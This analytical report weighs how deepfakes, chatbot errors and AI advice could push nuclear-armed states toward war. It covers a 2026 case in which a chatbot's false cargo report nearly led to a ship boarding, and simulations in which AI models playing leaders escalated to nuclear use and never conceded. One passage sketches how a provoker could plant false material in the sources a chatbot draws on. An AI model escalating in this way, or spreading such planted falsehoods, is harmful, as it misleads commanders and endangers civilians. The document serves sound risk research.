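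If the warning seems real, officers connect the president to an emergency conference with the defence secretary and military commanders, who describe the attack and the options. According to the Congressional Research Service, the president can then order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the armed forces can overrule the order. Officers who doubted that the order was legal would be more likely to ask for changes than to refuse. A missile from Russia would take about 30 minutes to arrive, and one from a submarine near the coast perhaps half that. Detecting the attack and transmitting an order would use some of that time, and some analysts think the president would have less than 10 minutes to decide.

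That estimate assumes the president wants to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons after detecting an attack but before it lands. American and Russian forces are both ready to do this. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads worldwide were on high alert in January 2026, nearly all of them American or Russian, according to figures in The Wire's *India Deploys 12 Nuclear Warheads Mounted on Missiles During Peacetime*. But current policy also allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate afterwards with the weapons that survive, such as those on submarines at sea, as Erin Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, an explainer for the Council on Foreign Relations.

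### How China, India and Pakistan differ

China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, and for decades it stored its warheads apart from its missiles, so its leaders had no need to decide in minutes. But the US defence department believes China can now detect incoming missiles and fire back before they land. Richter and Tom (2026), in *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, conclude that China probably has no firm rule requiring two kinds of sensor to agree, although it has both satellites and radars. Chinese researchers have instead concentrated on combining data from many sensors into a single assessment, often with machine learning. This may be more accurate on average, but an operator who sees only the combined assessment can't tell whether the satellites and radars agree. Richter and Tom rely mostly on published Chinese research, which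 they admit can't establish what the armed forces actually do.

In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, who also leads the Communist Party, can order a nuclear launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

India has also promised not to strike first. If it keeps that promise, it will retaliate only after a nuclear weapon has exploded, and a fake video couldn't pass for a real explosion for long. India has traditionally kept its warheads and missiles apart under close political control. But South Asian Voices (2026) reports that about 12 warheads may now be on one submarine, though the estimate is very uncertain, and that India is developing missiles in sealed canisters that can be ready in minutes instead of hours.

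Pakistan has made no such promise. Its president said in 2002 that it would use nuclear weapons only if its existence as a state was at stake, according to the BBC's *How real is the risk of nuclear war between India and Pakistan?* Pakistan stores its warheads in pieces, and CISS (2026), a Pakistani think tank, estimates that Pakistan would need days to weeks to launch, while India would need minutes to hours. CISS has some motive to portray India as readier to launch, and its estimate applies to peacetime. Research summarised by South Asian Voices classes Pakistan as a country that controls its weapons centrally in peacetime but quickly passes authority to lower commanders in a crisis. An opinion article in ThePrint, an Indian news site, says a recent constitutional amendment gave Pakistan's army sole authority over nuclear command.

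A missile fired between India and Pakistan would arrive in five to ten minutes, according to *Missile-Induced Systemic Compression And Crisis Stability In South Asia*. Neither government could count on launching its own missiles before it landed. Someone trying to provoke a war would therefore gain less from faking a missile attack on India or Pakistan than on the United States or Russia. But the short warning time also gives Pakistan a reason to assemble and disperse its nuclear weapons early in a crisis, before it knows whether the threat is real.

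### What stopped earlier false alarms

On 26 September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched one missile, then four more. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles and that he didn't trust the system, which was new. Ground radars never detected anything. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight reflected from high clouds as the heat of missile engines.

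Petrov's judgment was the first safeguard to work, because he had to report before the radars could show whether the missiles were real. A forged recording might have changed what he expected to see, though it could not have put missiles on his screen. If he had heard a convincing tape that week of American generals planning a small surprise strike on the Soviet leadership, an attack with five missiles would have made sense to him. A fake could therefore have weakened this safeguard, but only if it happened to coincide with a technical fault.

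False alarms used to be common enough to coincide with a crisis sustained by forgery. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of 1,152 moderately serious false alarms in American warning systems between 1977 and 1984, nearly three a week. At that rate, a forger who kept a crisis going for two weeks could have expected five or six false alarms in that time.

On 25 January 1995 Russian radar crews detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, but it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated. Norway had announced the launch weeks earlier, but the message had not reached the crews. After several minutes they could see that the rocket was not heading for Russia. Experts disagree about how dangerous the incident was. Good relations with the West helped, as Yeltsin had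 little reason to expect an attack. A forger could have destroyed that trust, but the crews would still have seen that the rocket was not heading for Russia.

The Hawaii alert of 2018 was closer to a forged message. On 13 January, during a drill, an employee of the state's emergency agency sent a warning to phones across Hawaii that a missile was coming and that this was not a drill. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction to the same phones. The armed forces knew within minutes that the warning was false, because their satellites and radars had detected no launch. A more convincing message would not have changed that. North Korea, the obvious suspect, has no comparable warning satellites, so if it had concluded that the Americans believed they were under attack, it would have had few ways of checking whether they were about to retaliate.

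An earlier American incident shows what might happen if false data entered the warning system itself. In November 1979, data from a training exercise appeared on live screens at the North American air defence headquarters as a large Soviet attack. Officers contacted the satellite and radar stations directly and learned that the stations had detected nothing. To get past that check, an intruder would have to falsify the satellite and radar data consistently, or control the lines officers use to contact the stations.

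None of the 1,152 American alarms led to a launch. By the rule of thumb used earlier for cyberattacks, the chance that an ordinary false alarm leads to a launch is unlikely to be above 3/1,152, or about 0.3%. But most of those alarms came in calm periods, and no similar count exists for alarms during a confrontation. US Strategic Command has written procedures for managing errors in its warning system, and *USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 Missile EW and NC3* (Hayes, 2026) suggests that nuclear states should share such procedures with one another.

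### A fake attack and a slow crisis

A deception could lead to nuclear war either by making it look as if an attack is already under way or by making a crisis worse over several days.

If a fake video showed missiles rising from Russia but neither satellites nor radars detected any, American officers would have a strong reason to disbelieve it. The video would also have to provoke a response within minutes, before it became clear that no missiles had landed. Some other attacks are harder to rule out. Cruise missiles and stealth aircraft give off much less heat than ballistic missiles, as Richter and Tom point out. A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, would not set off the sensors that detect nuclear explosions. But these attacks are also smaller, so a government would have less reason to respond within minutes.

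A fake can worsen a crisis without contradicting any sensor data, because it can misrepresent what the other side intends, which radar can't measure. Suppose a forged recording convinces Pakistan's generals that India is about to bomb their nuclear stores. They begin moving the warheads out, and Indian satellites photograph the trucks leaving the bunkers. India then raises its own alert, which Pakistan detects. Even if someone then exposes the recording as a forgery, each government still has genuine evidence from its own sources that the other is preparing for nuclear war.

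Something like this seems to have happened in 2019, apparently without a forgery. India had bombed a militant camp in Pakistan, and Pakistan had shot down an Indian jet. According to the BBC, Mike Pompeo, then the US secretary of state, wrote in his memoir that he was woken at night to speak to an Indian counterpart who feared that Pakistan was preparing its nuclear weapons. Pompeo wrote that Pakistan's army chief denied this and suspected India of doing the same, and that American diplomats needed a few hours to convince each side that it was wrong. Some Indian officials have doubted parts of this story. If it is right, two countries can come to suspect each other of preparing for nuclear war even without a forgery, and outsiders whom both sides will talk to can ease that suspicion.

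The Irregular Warfare Center reports that during the May 2025 fighting between India and Pakistan, AI-generated audio of a senior Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert circulated on social media, along with fabricated satellite images of destroyed airfields. At about the same time, Pakistan's military announced a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear arsenal, and the defence minister then denied that one was planned. Contradictory official statements like these make a fake alert more believable. There is no public sign that the audio led India to change its nuclear forces, and the ceasefire came the same day as the military's announcement.

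### Dumbacher and the Bulletin

The best-known recent argument that deepfakes could lead to nuclear war is Dumbacher's (2025) Foreign Affairs article, *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday*, which identifies the president's phone as a weak spot. President Trump and his advisers see and repost AI-made material. A president can order a nuclear strike, including a first strike, without consulting anyone, and nobody can recall a missile after launch. Deceiving the president for a few minutes could therefore be enough to cause a nuclear strike.

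Dumbacher warns that a fake video could change how leaders interpret a warning, but does not claim that it could pass for a satellite warning. A president who has just watched a fake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese exercise for an assault on an American ally. Officials trying to verify a warning also look at foreign leaders' statements, news sites and social media for context, so fakes could mislead them too. Dumbacher also worries about armed forces using AI to interpret warning data, since the AI might report an attack that isn't happening and people tend to defer to machines.

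The article's strongest point is about context, because it explains how a fake could matter even when the sensors work. The examples are weaker. Dumbacher cites deepfakes of Zelensky telling Ukrainians to disarm and Putin announcing full mobilisation, but neither is known to have changed a military decision. A deception that lasts a few minutes is also dangerous only if the president is deciding at the time.

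In March 2026 the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists devoted much of an issue to disinformation. Its main article on this subject, *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation* by Herb Lin of Stanford University, argues that language models increase the number of people who could be a threat, because they produce false material in enormous volume and require little expertise. According to a Bulletin newsletter (2026), the article's three scenarios concern Taiwan, a confrontation between the United States and North Korea, and a NATO exercise that sets off a crisis in Europe. All three are crises that develop over time, not imitations of a missile attack.

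Some of Lin's claims need more evidence than invented scenarios can provide. In a passage reprinted by the Genetic Literacy Project (2026), Lin writes that synthetic content often influences early assessments and crisis briefings more than traditional intelligence does, but none of the known cases shows this.

In a real case from October 2022, Russia claimed that Ukraine was about to set off a dirty bomb. Polina Sinovets argues, in an article summarised by Drollette, that Putin used deepfakes and other disinformation to justify in advance a possible Russian nuclear strike. In this account, he aimed to deter Ukraine and its allies from attacking while Russia withdrew 20,000 to 30,000 troops across the Dnipro River. The claim was a pretext rather than an attempt at catalytic war, because Russia was already fighting and would have used the weapon itself. The United States, Britain and France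 rejected the claim almost immediately, and international inspectors visited the sites that Russia had named and found nothing. Russia withdrew without using a nuclear weapon.

### Reasons to wait

The main objection to these arguments is that leaders have other sources of information and very strong reasons to wait for them. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts think a president and their advisers would be unlikely to interpret ambiguous warnings as an all-out attack. If the United States waited during a real attack, it would lose many of its silo-based missiles but could still retaliate from its submarines, whereas launching in response to a false alarm would start a nuclear war. Dumbacher likewise argues that accuracy should come before speed.

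The objection is weaker for a country whose weapons might not survive a first strike. North Korea has few missiles and no reliable submarine force, so it could lose them all by waiting. The objection is also weaker in a slow crisis. Waiting for proof before firing is sensible, but generals who wait will usually move their weapons somewhere safer in the meantime, which alarms the other side.

AI could also make warnings more reliable. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, describes software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Similar tools could compare a suspected launch with the heat patterns of earlier launches, or detect a faulty sensor. If these tools work, faking an attack would be harder because officials would have even better evidence that none was under way. The tools would help much less against a fake that worsens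 a crisis, since, as Agahi says, deciding whether a launch is a threat requires political and military context that AI may lack.

AI Frontiers gives a different reason for scepticism. It argues that no political leader would hand the most important decision of their life to a machine, so the fear of AI launching nuclear weapons is mostly misplaced. But it agrees that AI is making nuclear war more likely by misleading people and reducing the time they have to decide. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, then dropped them. A deception that forces a decision on the first day could remove that chance to reconsider.

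### From a small war to a great-power war

A provoker might find it easier to start or widen a small war than to trick a great power directly. Kempkey and colleagues offer a model of how such a war could grow into one between great powers:

rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposing sides × chance of escalation × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

They present the result as the chance of great-power war given that a smaller war has occurred. In that case the first term should drop out, since the smaller war has already happened. With that term included, the formula makes more sense as the expected number of great-power wars over some period.

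The effect of the last term is easy to underestimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten smaller wars in a decade, that great powers join on opposing sides in 20% of them, that 10% of those start to escalate, and that governments defuse 95% of the escalations. The expected number of great-power wars is 10 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.01. If governments defuse only 90%, the expected number doubles to 0.02, just as it would if there were twice as many smaller wars.

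Kempkey and colleagues think that AI is "somewhat likely" to move the last three terms in the dangerous direction. Great powers may join more wars because AI-equipped proxies are cheaper and easier to disown. Escalation may become more common because autonomous weapons can hit the wrong target and leaders have less time to decide. De-escalation may become harder because disinformation interferes with communication in a crisis. A successful provoker could also increase the first term by starting a small war that would not otherwise have happened.

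They acknowledge that the historical evidence is awkward for their argument, since the Cold War produced dozens of proxy wars but no direct war between the superpowers. They attribute this to very effective de-escalation, not to low pressure to escalate. As evidence of that pressure, they cite the frequent false alarms and a study of 58 cases in which a great power had committed itself to defending an ally. The adversary escalated anyway in 41% of those cases. Their explanation is plausible, but the absence of a direct war can't prove it, because the record would look the same if the pressure had been lower than they think.

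As with terrorism, they judge only whether AI raises or lowers these terms, not by how much, and they think the overall increase may be small. AI might even help by improving early warning and communication. Their reasons for expecting AI to make things worse are mostly arguments from how past wars grew, not measurements of what AI has done. The model also stops at great-power war, which need not become nuclear, and leaves out one of the shortest routes to nuclear war, a war between India and Pakistan. Both have nuclear weapons, but the model doesn't class them as great powers, so it counts a war between them as a smaller war.

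### How likely forecasters think nuclear war is

No one can calculate the chance of nuclear war from its past frequency, because the only nuclear attacks came in 1945, when only one country had the bomb. The alternative is to ask experts and skilled forecasters. The largest survey of this kind is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024). It asked 110 experts and 41 "superforecasters", people with a strong record of accurate predictions, for the chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5% among experts and 1% among superforecasters.

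Both groups also estimated the chance of particular events by 2030 and how each would change their forecast for 2045. The survey defined inadvertent use as a launch by a state that wrongly believes it is under attack and thinks it is retaliating.

| Event by 2030 | Experts | Superforecasters | Change in the 2045 forecast (experts / superforecasters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inadvertent use of a nuclear weapon | 1.3% | 0.1% | 3 times / 3 times |
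| Deliberate use of a nuclear weapon, excluding tests | 1% | 0.5% | 4 times / 6.7 times |
| Fighting between Russia and the United States with 500 deaths | 5% | 1.8% | 3.1 times / 2.8 times |
| Chinese invasion of Taiwan | 25% | 19% | 2.3 times / 1.9 times |
| Fighting between India and Pakistan with 500 deaths | 20% | 6.5% | 1.4 times / no change |

A fake attack that led to the use of nuclear weapons would count as inadvertent use, but the category also includes every mistake that nobody planned. The two groups' estimates for inadvertent use differ by a factor of 13. The experts differ even more among themselves, with the middle half of their answers ranging from 0.1% to 10%.

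Other surveys asked different questions, so their results are hard to compare. In 1997, the median estimate among 11 nuclear experts was a 29% chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat by 2047. In a 2005 survey of 79 experts, the median estimate was a 20% chance of a nuclear attack within ten years. No attack occurred, but that doesn't show the estimate was wrong, because an event with a 20% chance usually doesn't happen.

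More recent work has not changed the picture much. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes a pilot study of how far skilled forecasters and experts agree about nuclear use and escalation. The Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war*, an abstract for a Harvard seminar, gives the same 5% and 1% and seems to be based on the 2024 survey. It adds that respondents considered a shared system for crisis communication the most promising reform and ending the president's sole authority relatively unimportant. This is consistent with the danger coming mainly from slow crises, in which governments have time to call each other if they have a line they trust. Dumbacher notes that Washington has such a hotline with Moscow but not with Beijing.

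These forecasts put a rough ceiling on E. Spread evenly over the years to 2045, the experts' median of 5% comes to about 2.4% a decade, and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.5%. Suppose there are two serious attempts a decade and 15% of them cause at least an alert, both within the ranges suggested earlier. That makes 0.3 successful deceptions a decade. If they accounted for all of the forecast risk of nuclear war, E would be 2.4%/0.3, or 8%, using the experts' figure and about 1.6% using the superforecasters'. But most of the risk must come from ordinary disputes, invasions and accidents. If deception accounts for a tenth of it, which is only a guess, E falls to between about 0.2% and 0.8%.

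The survey counted only wars that kill more than 10 million people, so the chance of any nuclear use after a deception would be somewhat higher. An estimate of 0.1% to 1% is reasonable for a deception that causes an alert between two nuclear powers that are not yet fighting, as in 2008. If they are already exchanging missiles, as India and Pakistan were in May 2025, E could plausibly be several percent.

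## How the same tools could start a war that nobody intends

The estimates so far assume that somebody wants a war. In spring 2026 the American armed forces came close to boarding a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that nobody had planted. An analyst had asked a chatbot about the ship's cargo, and the chatbot had given a wrong answer. Mistakes like this could lead to inadvertent escalation, in which a conflict grows because one side misreads the other, though neither wants it to.

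### The Chinese ship

CNN first reported on 18 September 2026 that a false intelligence report made using AI had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran (Lillis and Cohen, 2026, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*). The intelligence report said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program.

The mistake began when an analyst at US Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo list, which came from the command's Pacific branch in Hawaii. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the material on board. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as a standard intelligence report, and sent it out. The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Just before the operation, officials examined the report more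 closely, found the mistake and learned that AI had produced it. They called off the boarding, and the ship continued its voyage, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*.

This account comes entirely from sources CNN did not name. Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026) quotes CNN as saying that four sources described the plans to intercept the ship. Two said armed personnel were preparing to board, and two said aircraft were in the air. Only one called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN. Three Democratic senators have asked for inspectors general to investigate, but Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that their letter cites public reports and adds no independent confirmation.

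Ynetnews reports that CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying, or whether the analyst had used a commercial chatbot or one built for the government. A government system would fall outside this report's definition of existing AI tools, but the difference may be small. A former senior official told CNN that the internal tools were mostly copies of commercial products "wearing lipstick", according to Israel National News.

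It is also unclear who had approved the boarding and what made officials look at the report again. If a rule required them to check the evidence before any boarding, the system worked, though late, but if one officer just happened to be suspicious, the United States was lucky.

The claim that the report almost started a war is one person's judgment, and an older case suggests it may be too strong. In 1993 American intelligence wrongly concluded that a Chinese container ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in a Saudi port found none. China angrily demanded an apology and didn't get one, but neither country used force. A surprise boarding by armed troops in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, especially if sailors had died, and China is much stronger now. Even so, the boarding would have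 had to lead to fighting, and the fighting to escalate a great deal, before anyone considered nuclear weapons.

The Yinhe case also shows that intelligence services could make this kind of mistake long before chatbots. In 2026, AI probably made the mistake look convincing and sped it up, since one of CNN's sources said that "AI allows you to get to a bad idea faster."

### Which checks failed

The analyst was the first check on the chatbot's answer, and comparing it with the manifest might have revealed that the manifest didn't support it. But the chatbot had also drawn on other material, including intercepts, so the analyst may have assumed that the evidence was in that material. Veteran intelligence officials told CNN that AI has increased the pressure to produce reports quickly, and that younger analysts who are used to these tools may trust them too readily.

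The second use of AI made the mistake harder for anyone else to notice. A report in the standard format looks like the work of a trained analyst who has already verified it, so it seems to need less checking than a chatbot's answer. Officials seem to have learned about the AI only when they investigated, so the report can't have carried a clear warning. If anyone reviewed it before it went out, they missed the error too.

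The commanders who received it treated it as accurate. That was not unreasonable, since preparing an operation takes time and they could still cancel it. But they were all relying on one colleague's unchecked answer. The false reports of captured towns in Ukraine exposed the same weakness.

The check that worked, a return to the underlying intelligence, came after the military had committed aircraft and a boarding party, when officers would have found it awkward to stop. If the target had been a missile launcher about to move, the officers would have had less time and might not have made the check at all.

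That last check does not always work. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that, in the same war, the military missed a note that one of its targets was a school. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it. Some of the danger therefore comes from a shortage of people who can check a machine's work, which better chatbots would not fix.

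Different parts of the government also use different tools under different safety standards, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, and no single standard covers how officials verify what the tools produce. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy aims to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. The wrong answer about the cargo was an accident, but this combination of wide use and weak rules is structural, so correcting one chatbot or disciplining one analyst would leave it in place.

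### What the episode says about deliberate deception

A planted falsehood could reach commanders the same way. If a provoker got false material into the sources an analyst's chatbot draws on, they would not need to reach a general or imitate a minister, because the analyst would pass the claim on in good faith and in a format that commanders trust. In this respect the episode is more worrying than the deepfakes that millions of people watched without any effect on the armed forces.

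The check that stopped the boarding might also work less well against deliberate deception. When a chatbot invents a claim, an official can usually catch the error by going back to the source. But if a forger had altered the manifest itself, the official would have read the forged version and might have taken it as confirmation. Only separate evidence, such as photographs of the cargo being loaded or a call to the shipping company, could then have exposed the forgery.

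But the episode doesn't show that someone could cause such an error deliberately. They would have to guess what an analyst would ask and which sources the chatbot would use, some of which were classified. The error also happened to concern a ship that American forces could reach, while they were looking for that kind of cargo. Anyone trying to bring about the same coincidence would probably fail many times first.

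Nobody was attempting a deception in this episode, so it can't count as a success when estimating S, the chance that a deception works. It is better evidence of how far a false claim can get once it is in a trusted report.

### AI models as leaders in a simulated crisis

An analyst who uses a chatbot for facts may also use one for advice. The best-known study of how AI models behave in a nuclear crisis is *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026). Kenneth Payne, of King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play national leaders against one another. Newer models have since replaced all three.

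The models played 21 games, with 329 turns in total, each as the leader of a nuclear-armed superpower. The crises included a test of an alliance, a competition for resources, the fear of a first strike and a threat to the regime's survival. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation and predicted the other's next move. Each then announced an intention and separately chose an action, which did not have to match the intention. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war, on an escalation ladder adapted from Herman Kahn's.

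Payne distinguished tactical nuclear weapons, for use on the battlefield, from strategic attacks on the enemy's homeland. The table shows the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signals, such as alerts | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of a strategic attack | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
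| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

In Payne's results, both sides sent nuclear signals, which include alerts and demonstrations, in 95% of the games. Many news reports said instead that the models had used nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. The models did still use tactical nuclear weapons very often, but all-out war occurred only three times.

Even when losing badly, no model ever chose any of the ladder's eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender. Nuclear threats and attacks rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25% of nuclear-level actions, and after only 18% of those that involved tactical use or worse.

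GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. An officer who had tried out such a model in an exercise without time pressure might therefore get very different advice in a real crisis. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so some of the difference could come from other features of those scenarios.

The rule for accidents is the weakest part of the design. Whenever a model chose a nuclear-level action, the game had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with an action one to three rungs higher. The other side saw only the resulting action and could not know it was an accident. Payne meant this to imitate miscommunication, technical failure and unauthorised acts. But real failures can also weaken an action, as when an order never arrives, while the game's accidents could only escalate it.

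That rule produced two of the three all-out wars. In both, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, a final nuclear warning in one and an expanded nuclear campaign in the other, and an accident turned it into all-out war. Gemini chose the third deliberately. Payne says so, but also writes that both Gemini and GPT-5.2 "proved willing" to go that far, in contrast to Claude. With so few cases, the difference between GPT-5.2 and Claude in reaching all-out war may be due to luck.

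The rule also explains another widely repeated result, that accidents occurred in 86% of the games. If each nuclear-level action has a 10% chance of an accident and a game has 20 such actions, the chance of at least one accident is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. The 86% therefore results mostly from the rules and is weak evidence about the models' judgment.

The study had no human players, so it can't support headlines claiming that AI is more warlike than people. But Payne cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

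More detailed scenarios may produce more cautious play. In RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like Payne's offer limited insight into real escalation. Keay gave an AI model military doctrine, historical cases and lessons from war games, then had it weigh escalation against restraint in hundreds of runs of two scenarios, a war over Taiwan in 2030 and a war between the United States, China and Russia in 2035. Nuclear use usually came when one side was about to lose the conventional fighting in a region, and it mostly stayed limited. Exercises with people had similar results. The similarity is only modest support for the model's results, because the model had been given lessons from such exercises and may have repeated them.

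*A mesterséges intelligencia a legtöbb háborús konfliktust atombombával próbálná megoldani* (2026), an article on the Hungarian science site Qubit, reports that Payne thinks it unlikely that anyone would let AI decide whether to use nuclear weapons. The study matters more as a warning about advice from AI. A staff officer who asks a chatbot for options may get a list that leans towards escalation and leaves out concessions, and may pass it on without saying where it came from.

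### Why leaders would keep the decision, and what Singer fears instead

Peter Singer, a strategist who writes about technology and war (not the philosopher), gave the fullest reply to such studies in the June 2026 article for AI Frontiers. Besides the argument that no leader would give up the most important decision of their life, Singer points to technical obstacles. An AI system trusted with nuclear weapons would have to withstand enemies who feed it false data, which AI has always had trouble doing, and there are no past nuclear wars to train it on.

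Governments show little sign of wanting AI to make nuclear launch decisions. A US law for the fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that AI should never have the authority to launch. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from China's armed forces found none about nuclear decisions, but this is limited evidence because a military would be unlikely to advertise such a project.

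Some leaders might still gain from automating a nuclear threat. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that such a threat is more believable if the leader can no longer back down. They described a crisis to more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 citizens, in which Russia attacks Estonia and threatens a nuclear strike if NATO intervenes. When a machine would carry out the threat, citizens were over 13% more likely to believe it and the politicians were about 9% more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. If about 50 politicians read each version, the politicians' result could easily be chance. A leader could also get much of the benefit by bluffing about having such a machine.

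Singer is probably right that leaders will keep the decision to launch, but they could still act on a machine's mistake. The commanders who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently did not know they were following a chatbot. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* makes a similar point about the international consensus on human control. It warns that AI throughout the wider military system may give leaders false confidence in the information they use, a risk that remains even if a human is in charge of the launch.

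Singer thinks three other dangers deserve more attention:

- **Arms racing.** Governments tend to believe that a small lead in AI could be decisive and perhaps permanent. Before the First World War, Germany built about 59% as many large warships as Britain and still posed a threat. Today China deters the United States with about 16% as many nuclear warheads. Singer thinks no government would accept being that far behind in AI, so each side's investment frightens the other.
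- **Miscalculation.** AI systems make mistakes in war because no two wars are alike and their training data never fully represents the next one. People also misjudge the technology. In 1914 many officers wrongly believed that railways and fast-firing guns favoured the attacker, and Singer sees the same belief about AI today. Spies can count ships and missiles, but they can't easily measure what a rival's AI can do.
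- **Less time to decide.** Some new missiles use AI-enabled guidance to manoeuvre around sensors and defences. Singer says that they could cut the time for a decision from about 15 to 30 minutes to less than ten.

Only miscalculation clearly involves tools that anyone can buy. It also has the best evidence, since the Chinese ship episode happened much as one would expect from Singer's article. The arms race involves whole economies and secret military systems. The claim about missiles needs qualifying because early-warning satellites can still detect the launch, though a country without them would have a much greater problem.

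These dangers also reinforce one another. A government that fears falling behind will start using AI before it has rules for checking it, as the United States seems to have done. If the government also expects the attacker to win, it will be less willing to wait while somebody checks the AI.

### When the information is accurate

Better fact-checking would have prevented the Chinese ship episode, but it might not be enough in other cases. In an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that current AI could contribute to a nuclear war just by putting more pressure on people whose judgment is already poor when the stakes are this high. It would not need to launch a weapon, recommend a strike or intend any harm.

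They emphasise "psychic numbing", a weakness in which people's feelings do not keep pace with the number of victims. Their evidence is a survey experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults. Participants read about a ground war with Iran that the United States could win, and about a nuclear strike on a city that would end the war sooner and save American troops. Support for the strike was 31.6% among those told it would kill 100,000 civilians, and only four percentage points lower, at 27.6%, among those told it would kill 2 million.

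The researchers then showed participants both options together. Support for killing 2 million fell to 5.1%, so a direct comparison helped people notice the difference. But total support for a nuclear strike rose to 40%, mostly because the smaller strike now looked moderate. An adviser, human or machine, can therefore change what people choose by how it arranges the options, even if every number is correct.

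Slovic and Lin also imagine a military exercise in which AI correctly detects mobile missile launchers moving, and a worried official thinks the movement means more than it does. No sensor has failed, so the safeguards that stopped past false alarms would not help.

The experiment is good evidence that ordinary people respond weakly to large numbers of deaths, but much weaker evidence about AI, because it didn't involve any. Nobody has tested whether people who receive many AI-written summaries make worse choices than people who receive a few written by human analysts. The participants also knew that nobody would die. Unlike a president, they had no generals or allies to argue with them, though a president might have only a few minutes to hear those arguments.

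AI could also reduce the numbing. If people notice the difference between two death tolls when they see them side by side, a program could add that comparison to every list of options and include options that kill nobody. But someone would have to decide to build the program that way, and an army in a hurry may not do so.

### Is error likelier than malice?

Mistakes have more chances to start a war than deliberate provocations do. Serious attempts to provoke a war between nuclear powers may occur only once or a few times a decade, while soldiers and analysts use AI every day. But most of their mistakes are harmless, and colleagues catch many of the others. Whether mistakes are the greater risk depends on how many dangerous ones go uncaught.

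Suppose, with invented numbers, that analysts in nuclear-armed states produce 10,000 AI-assisted reports a year about nuclear-armed rivals. One in 1,000 contains a false claim serious enough to cause a military alert, and checks stop 99% of those claims. Error then causes one false alert a decade. That is about three times as many as deliberate deception, which would cause 0.3 a decade on the earlier guesses of two attempts a decade, each with a 15% chance of causing an alert. If checks stop 99.9% of the false claims, error causes only 0.1 alerts a decade, a third as many as deception.

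A deception may also be more dangerous than an error when it does succeed. A provoker can choose the worst moment, deceive both sides and supply new evidence when somebody starts to doubt the old. Nobody defends an error this way, so close checking usually exposes it. But an error can start inside a trusted report, where an outsider would struggle to place a forgery. Errors can also come at dangerous moments, because armies use their tools most heavily during wars and crises.

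There is slightly more public evidence for the danger from AI error than for the danger from AI-made deception. In the reported case of the Chinese ship, an AI mistake set one nuclear power's forces in motion against another. No AI-made deception is known to have done so. One case is very little evidence, though, and a successful deception might never become public. One of CNN's sources said that similar AI errors had happened before in the intelligence community, which suggests that the ship incident was not isolated.

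Existing tools seem more likely to cause a dangerous crisis through error than through deliberate misuse. It is less clear whether the same is true of nuclear war, because that also depends on how far each kind of crisis would escalate.

The most useful evidence would be a count of AI mistakes in American intelligence reports, along with the stage at which someone caught each one. The inspectors general could produce it if they get the access the senators want for them. They would also need to count the mistakes in reports written without AI, since human analysts make mistakes too, as they did in the Yinhe case. If AI-assisted reports are no worse, the remaining concern would be that there are many more of them.

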